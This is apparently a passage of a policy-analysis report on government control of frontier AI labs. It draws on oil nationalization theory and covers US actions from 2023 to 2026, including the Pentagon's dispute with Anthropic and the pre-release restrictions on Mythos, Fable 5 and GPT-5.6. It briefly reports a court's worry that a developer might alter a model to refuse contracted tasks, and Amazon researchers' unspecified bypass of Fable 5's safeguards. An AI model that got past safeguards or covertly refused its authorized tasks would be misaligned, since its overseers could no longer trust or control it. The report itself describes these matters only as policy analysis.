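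In 2006 oil averaged about $65 a barrel. A state environmental agency threatened to withdraw the project's licence, and in December the investors sold 50 percent plus one share to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. The sale reduced Shell's holding to 27.5 percent. Gazprom paid about $7.5 billion, which valued the whole project at about $15 billion, less than the main phase was expected to cost. Stroebel and van Benthem note that the price was considered far below market value. According to FREE Policy Briefs (2022), most observers doubted the environmental motive and saw a textbook case of a government breaking its promises once the investors had spent their money.

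The case fits Vernon's theory well, except that the government was not reacting to unexpectedly large profits, since the project was over budget and its gas plant was unfinished. The high oil price instead made the project more valuable and Russia less dependent on foreign money.

Sakhalin-2 fits the hypothesis about technological standing poorly. The project included Russia's first plant for liquefying natural gas, a technology in which the country was behind. The government took control anyway, but it left Shell with more than a quarter of the project, which gave the company a reason to keep supplying its expertise.

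### Why countries sell again

Governments also privatize companies they have nationalized. *Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (Chang, Hevia and Loayza, 2010) explains this cycle as a choice between equality and efficiency. State ownership spreads the income from a resource more evenly but weakens the incentive to work hard. Which matters more depends on conditions such as the commodity's price and the tax system. When the price is high, private ownership can leave very large gains in a few hands, which strengthens the case for nationalizing. When the price falls, there is less to share, and an inefficient state company becomes harder to defend. A good tax system weakens the case for nationalizing whether the price is high or low, because the government can share the gains without running the company.

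Canada went through such a cycle. It created the state company Petro-Canada in 1975, soon after oil prices had jumped. In 1991, with oil much cheaper, a conservative government sold the first 30 percent. The state held only 19 percent by 1995 and sold its last shares in 2004, according to Mahdavi. The fall in prices may explain the sales, but so may a change in the politics of ownership. That change had also happened in Britain, which was selling state companies in the same period.

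### Staff who can leave and data centers that cannot

The oil studies measure what a company is worth and how easily a government can take it, but not whether the country leads its rivals. They predict takeovers when companies are valuable, while the broad version of the standing hypothesis predicts them when the country is ahead. For AI, these conditions are likely to coincide, because a country whose labs are ahead will usually have labs that are worth a great deal. If its government demanded a share of them, either theory could explain the demand.

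Bargaining power may also explain part of China's crackdown on its internet companies. Alibaba could not move its main business abroad because its customers were in China, just as Shell could not move a gas field. Officials acted when such companies were very valuable, and promised relief in 2022 after share prices had collapsed. But officials mostly imposed fines and rules, and oil nationalizations are poor evidence about such measures.

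The two theories make different predictions when a country leads but its companies would lose their value if the government took them over. Frontier AI labs may be such companies. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), written by a former lab employee, argues that a few researchers account for the difference between a leading lab and an average one. These researchers can easily move to a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many are rich enough to quit on principle. A government that replaced a lab's managers could not make the researchers work 80-hour weeks for the new ones.

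What the government does seize soon goes out of date. By jhallard's estimate, a model taken from a lab would no longer be among the best after about three months, and within a year it might be worse than what competitors could use. An oil field, by contrast, keeps producing even under an inefficient owner. In the invented example above, a seizure in a boom gained 70 and cost 40. If losing the staff raised the cost to 90, the government would leave the company alone even in the boom. The bargaining theory therefore predicts that governments will be careful with labs that depend on staff who can easily leave, however far ahead the country is, whereas the broad standing hypothesis predicts that a government confident of its lead will tighten its control anyway.

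jhallard's essay is an insider's opinion and offers no data on how many people would leave. It is consistent with Kobrin's results for manufacturers with fast-changing technology, though. A government can also make staff less mobile, as China has done by requiring some of them to get approval before travelling. In the United States many researchers depend on work visas, which gives officials some influence over where they work.

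The main counterargument is that AI has become a heavy industry. Training a frontier model takes land, buildings, chips and a lot of electricity, and a company can't move a data center abroad. jhallard accepts this, and thinks the government could seize a working data center and hand it to a more obedient lab within weeks, provided that lab was able to use it. Vernon's theory should apply to this physical infrastructure almost as it does to oil. The more a lab spends on buildings and power supply, the more it has to lose by refusing a government's demands.

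However, the data center often belongs to a cloud company that rents computing power to the lab. Seizing it would hurt the lab, but the cloud company would lose the investment, and the lab's staff could carry on wherever they found other chips. Chips also lose value as better ones come out, more slowly than models but much faster than oil in the ground. A government would probably gain more influence over a lab by threatening its supply of electricity or chips than by owning them.

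Bargaining power could shift towards governments if labs need fewer people. jhallard contrasts a lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second would resemble a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage, so a government might do best to wait. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code, although the researchers whose judgement matters most may be the last to become replaceable. If state control depends on bargaining power, it should increase as labs automate, even in a country that is losing its lead.

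Vernon and most of the oil studies deal with foreign companies. An American lab dealing with Washington has no foreign government to defend it, and moving abroad would mean leaving behind many of its customers, investors and data centers. It can still turn to voters, courts and Congress, and the statistics suggest that such checks offer real protection. The closest match to the oil cases would be a data center that an American company builds abroad on generous terms from the local government, which may want a better deal once the building is finished.

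## US rules on AI developers and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2023 to March 2026

In 2025 the US government dropped its main rule for AI developers and tried to stop the states from enforcing their own rules. Later that year the Pentagon began demanding more say over how it could use the developers' models, and in early 2026 it cut off Anthropic for refusing. Officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump described the United States as ahead of China, so that view can't by itself explain why the government loosened one kind of control and tightened another.

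### The 2023 order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share information about them with the government, including safety test results, and required companies to disclose large computing clusters. These were the order's main requirements for companies, and they rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

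The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold, so Biden was mainly preparing for later models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³. For computing clusters, it was a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

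The order required companies to report, but they didn't need permission to release anything. In the earlier illustrative model, s is close to zero for such a rule, so leaders' views of the race should hardly affect it. The Cairo Review argues that the order mattered because it normalized the principle that the state is entitled to unusual knowledge of powerful models and clusters.

Biden's officials thought the United States was ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In January 2025 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the United States led the world in AI development and chip design. But officials also worried about China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a national commission on AI warned in 2021 that China's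 progress "should concern all Americans", and Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

The order's thresholds suggest that danger was the motive, although a confident government adding a conduct rule also fits the standing hypothesis. The order covered biological models at a thousandth of the computing power it set for general ones. Fear of biological weapons explains that lower threshold far better than an effort to manage a race does. The officials who worried most about the race acted mainly against China, through the chip restrictions of October 2022.

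### Repeal a week before the DeepSeek shock

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, but American investors did not react until January 27, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at that time the largest one-day loss for any company. That day Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. The revocation therefore came before the reaction to R1, and the Republican Party's platform had promised it in July 2024, six months before R1's release.

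Three days after the repeal, and before the market fell, Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. A slogan is weak evidence of what he believed, but a president who had concluded that the country was behind would not talk about sustaining its dominance.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, later cited R1 as proof that the repeal was right. He said Biden had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, though it may be a good argument for it. The case therefore doesn't support the hypothesis, even though 2025 brought both a Chinese success and deregulation in Washington.

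### How companies used the race

R1 gave companies a new argument for looser rules. In March 2025 the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, conceded that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" but said it showed that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing." He counted 781 AI bills in American states that year and argued that such laws help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

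OpenAI proposed relief from state rules on frontier models for companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and security. It cited SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing before release, as an example of such rules. OpenAI also invoked China in asking for freedom to train on copyrighted works, more data centers and more government use of AI. Some of these requests may be sound policy, but all of them would have benefited OpenAI even if China had been ten years behind.

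Technology companies had used the argument long before R1. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work.) One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047 would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

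Supporters of stricter policies also cite the race with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter chip controls by warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily. According to a disclosure in the Transformer article, the publication's main funder also supported two research organisations that influenced Biden's approach to China.

Critics also say that Washington has misread China's aims. The Chinese government's main AI strategy focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Nor has Beijing pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. This is a good argument against the idea that the two governments are racing towards the same goal. It is less persuasive as an argument that Chinese companies couldn't catch up, since DeepSeek's founder wants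 to build AGI even though the state's strategy doesn't mention it. Chinese official thinking has also changed, as the party journal's November 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion shows.

The lobbying raises a problem of cause and effect for the standing hypothesis. If companies that want looser rules spread the fear of falling behind, the wish for looser rules comes before the fear, and lobbying partly shapes the government's view of its standing.

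### The AI Action Plan and state laws

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its submission that overriding state laws (preemption) would take an act of Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Both chambers knew about DeepSeek, but many senators in both parties wanted to protect state laws on subjects such as children's safety.

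The administration published its AI Action Plan three weeks later. The plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up approval of AI infrastructure, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to buy only language models free of what the administration considered ideological bias.

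Biden and Trump both believed the US was in a race with China, but their advisers disagreed about what winning meant. According to Transformer, important members of Biden's administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. They therefore concentrated on denying China chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". If winning means selling the most, domestic rules and export limits both seem to be obstacles because they reduce sales. Two governments with the same view of their country's technological standing can therefore treat companies differently.

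Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On December 11 Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Three days earlier he had written on social media that the United States was beating every country in AI, but that this would not last if 50 states were involved in rules and approvals.

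Trump said the country was ahead, then acted within days to loosen conduct rules. This is only moderate evidence against the standing hypothesis, because he had strong reasons to boast and was also warning that the lead was fragile. A leader who feels threatened and clears obstacles for companies better fits Taylor's theory of creative insecurity.

### Anthropic's two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon was already using them widely when it demanded new terms. The fullest account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's August ruling for Anthropic. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed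 its usual terms for these customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

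Amodei defended the limit on weapons by saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the limit on surveillance by saying that existing law predated what AI had made possible. For instance, an American agency can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could assemble millions of these records into personal profiles. That might well be lawful, in which case a contract allowing all lawful uses would not prevent it.

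The Pentagon considered the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. This argument is weak on weapons because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies but needs Anthropic's consent to change a contract.

The Pentagon's better argument was about who makes decisions in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit, and no commander would want to depend on that call. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon in court.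 A company may criticise the government and turn down its business, Thayer writes, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from the emails between Amodei and Michael that they were fighting over guardrails, not over access to the model.

### The measures against Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers and would never let suppliers hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Using the Act would imply that the military could not do without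 Claude, even though the supply-chain threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use.

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

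On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had usually applied to foreign opponents. In a four-page memo supporting the decision, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during military action. Yet on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

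### Opposite rulings in two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws with separate routes of appeal, as the company explains in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Defence procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
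| First ruling | March 26: designation suspended | April 8: suspension refused |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the first designation, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The government appealed on April 2. In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond what the procurement law allows, since that law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it.

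Lin also found the government's behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and officials were later discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The judges in Washington gave the military much more latitude. In their April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they said that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation. According to a summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The summary also cites Anthropic's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions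 or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon reviewed its decision and upheld it in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

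Katsas's worry is harder to dismiss than Michael's. Nobody showed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military computers, but a company that objects to a use could train its next model to refuse it. However, the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such a change.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the appeals court for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse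 (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and defence work, but Lin had ruled Hegseth's wider boycott unlawful.

### A sense of lead, dependence or authority

Trump sounded confident in his February 27 announcement, writing of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." His confidence and Hegseth's was about having other American suppliers, which is closer to the bargaining power of Vernon's oil states than to technological standing. A president who feared losing to China might have hesitated to damage one of the country's best labs, but neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or any other rival in his post.

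The Pentagon depended on Claude more than Trump admitted. Its 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell in early September, but on September 11 officials were still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). This dependence explains why the Pentagon wanted guaranteed use of Claude, why Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic and why he allowed six months for the change. It doesn't explain the ban, since a customer that badly needs a product has good reason to compromise with the seller.

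The Pentagon's concern for its authority best explains the demand. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, and he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Cairo Review also describes the conflict as one over who defines the boundary between lawful, safe and strategically necessary use. But the Pentagon could have protected its authority by buying from another supplier, without forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll. The most convincing explanation for that ban is Lin's finding that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic.

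The sequence fits the standing hypothesis, since Trump said in December 2025 that the United States was ahead and his government tightened control over a leading lab two months later. But the case adds little support, because a military that felt behind would insist just as much on deciding how to use its own weapons. The dates also suggest a different explanation. Within about four weeks, the administration moved to free AI companies from state rules and ordered military suppliers to give up their own limits. As with online commerce and encryption in 1997, leaders held the same view of the country's standing in both decisions, but the technologies or uses at issue differed in military value.

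## US review of AI models before release, April to December 2026

Five weeks after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced a model that made other parts of the government want to examine AI models before their release. Over the next three months, officials drafted a voluntary review process, Trump refused to sign it and then signed a shorter version, and the administration held back two companies' new models. Trump kept saying that the United States was ahead of China, once within hours of a decision. The Chinese record has few statements of belief that can be dated so closely to a decision.

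### Mythos and the first restrictions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos could also write code to exploit many of these flaws, mostly without human help. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before other models gained similar abilities.

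Biden's 2023 order had mainly prepared for dangers from later models, but Mythos already existed. Delaying its release was clearly useful because people could use the time to fix software flaws, though a delay would not make instructions for a biological weapon any safer.

In April, Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*). Fourteen months earlier, at a summit in Paris, he had warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives (CSIS, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also met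 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, although the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

Officials imposed the first restriction informally, by asking Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes the result as a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, but Kahn reports that the US government paid less attention to who received it.

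Administration officials disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's for approving medicines. Wiles publicly criticized the idea, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Economic and technology advisers worried about delays to new products, while national security officials worried about what the products could do. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that many of the proposals resembled parts of Biden's order, which Trump had revoked on his first day.

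### The order Trump refused to sign

By May 21 the White House had a text ready and had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it. A leaked draft, examined in detail in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), dealt mostly with the government's own computer security. One section let developers ask whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model". If so, they could give the government and selected partners early access for up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency would lead the classified tests that determined which models qualified. The draft expressly ruled out a compulsory licence.

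Even a voluntary review could be slow. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of AI, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review took the full 90 days, officials would be reviewing about six models at once. With a 30-day limit, they would be reviewing about two. Companies also wondered whether they could share a model with allied governments during the review, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

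The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he had disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

David Sacks had called Trump that morning. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Sacks then told Trump the review would work like a licence in practice, slow new releases and be easy for a later president to make compulsory.

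Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are less clear. Axios reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor reported that they and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order. Musk called a similar account in The Washington Post false. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), he wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. The industry was divided over the order, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

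Trump said the country was ahead and gave that as his reason for rejecting even a voluntary review. His explanation connects a belief about national standing to a decision more directly than anything in the Chinese cases, and it is evidence against the standing hypothesis. But the lead may not have been his real reason. One person familiar with the decision told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the lead was an excuse for something he already wanted to do, and the case is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, though still not evidence for it.

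### The order of June 2

Twelve days later Trump signed an order with the same title. Its text is nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). CSIS identifies one notable change, which cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. It interprets this as a compromise between officials who feared cyberattacks and officials who feared losing the US lead over China.

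The cut may be smaller than it looks, because in the signed text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) instead describes a review of up to a month before public release. If those partners test the model for several weeks, the government will have had it for much longer than a month by the time the public gets it.

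Biden had required companies to report their own test results once a model passed a computing-power threshold. Trump's order is voluntary for companies, but it offers agencies access to the model itself, and its threshold is based on the model's measured hacking ability. CSIS doubts that the order changes much in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. The order mainly brought in the security agencies and the Treasury.

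The administration presented the order as consistent with its earlier policy. The order's first sentence attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to over-regulate, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the rules Trump had already removed. Nothing suggests that Trump's view of China changed between May 21 and June 2, so that view can't explain why he refused one text and signed a very similar one. Pressure from inside the government is a more likely reason. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent had privately expressed alarm at the slow pace of AI policy even before the cancellation.

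Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary review. Two new frontier models arrived before then.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards against hacking, went to the public. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
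|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology |
| Authority | Export control directive, probably under a 2018 law | A request, with no legal authority cited |
| Start | June 12, three days after release | June 26, at launch |
| End | June 30, with Fable 5 back on July 1 | July 9 |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Effect | Withdrawal for all users | Access for about 20 approved organisations |

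The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was legally an exit control, and it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. In the 1990s Netscape had dealt with the encryption rules by selling a browser with strong encryption at home and a weaker one abroad, but Anthropic had no time to separate its customers like that.

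The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chips bound for China. Just Security calls the directive's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

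Amazon researchers had prompted the directive by reporting a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon raised its concerns with Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed no dangerous ability unique to its new models. In its tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, but the government offered no public evidence against its account. If Anthropic is right, the directive was based more on officials' fears than on measured danger.

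Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks working on new safeguards. On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter described by Fortune (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models, lend them staff and computing power for testing, and share its reports on hackers with them before publication. The June order had invited companies to offer this kind of early access voluntarily, and Anthropic did so after losing its best product for more than two weeks.

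While those controls were still in force, the two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. About 20 organisations took part in the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

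Accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Lutnick phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against a public release without approval. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent in an interview summarised in Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had received approval after CAISI tested the model. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

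Both descriptions can be literally true. No published rule required OpenAI to wait. But when the request came, Anthropic's two newest models had been off the market for 13 days, and any company could guess what might follow a refusal. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an order, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. This happened even with an order in place, because officials had not yet built the process it called for.

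### The task force and Trump's statements in the autumn

Trump's public remarks in the autumn were mixed. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. About two weeks later he met the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself.

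On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. His stated aim was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" while protecting the interests of Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibilities should be. Its members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The treasury secretary and Sacks, who had been on opposite sides in May, are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The choice of members therefore gives little idea of what they will recommend.

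In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). These positions are compatible if he wants limits that companies accept voluntarily or that officials negotiate in private, which is roughly the approach his administration had taken since April.

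Trump's remark about guardrails is the closest he came to the standing hypothesis. It implies that a country can accept some control as long as its lead is safe. In May he had used the same lead as a reason to avoid control. Public opinion may explain the change of tone better than any new assessment of China, because congressional elections took place in early November and many of his own voters wanted stricter rules. In May, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Kahn also cites a poll of Republican voters in which 79 percent favoured government safety tests before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll, so the exact figures deserve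 some caution.

### Bills before Congress

The events of June gave AI companies a reason to want a law. On the day of the directive, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, the company asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators who test models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state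 laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The court requirement is hard to meet, because the government would have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before anyone outside the company has used the model. It would also have protected Anthropic in June, when officials acted within hours and gave no detailed reasons. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the government could hardly have met the standard. But unless Congress also limited the export control law, the Commerce Department could still send another letter.

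Semafor reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was promoting state regulation of AI with the White House's approval, even though Trump's order of December 2025 had threatened states that passed such laws. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked Washington for relief from state rules, arguing that they helped China. Neither OpenAI nor the White House seems to have treated the race with China as a fixed reason to oppose state laws.

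### A secure lead, personal access or danger

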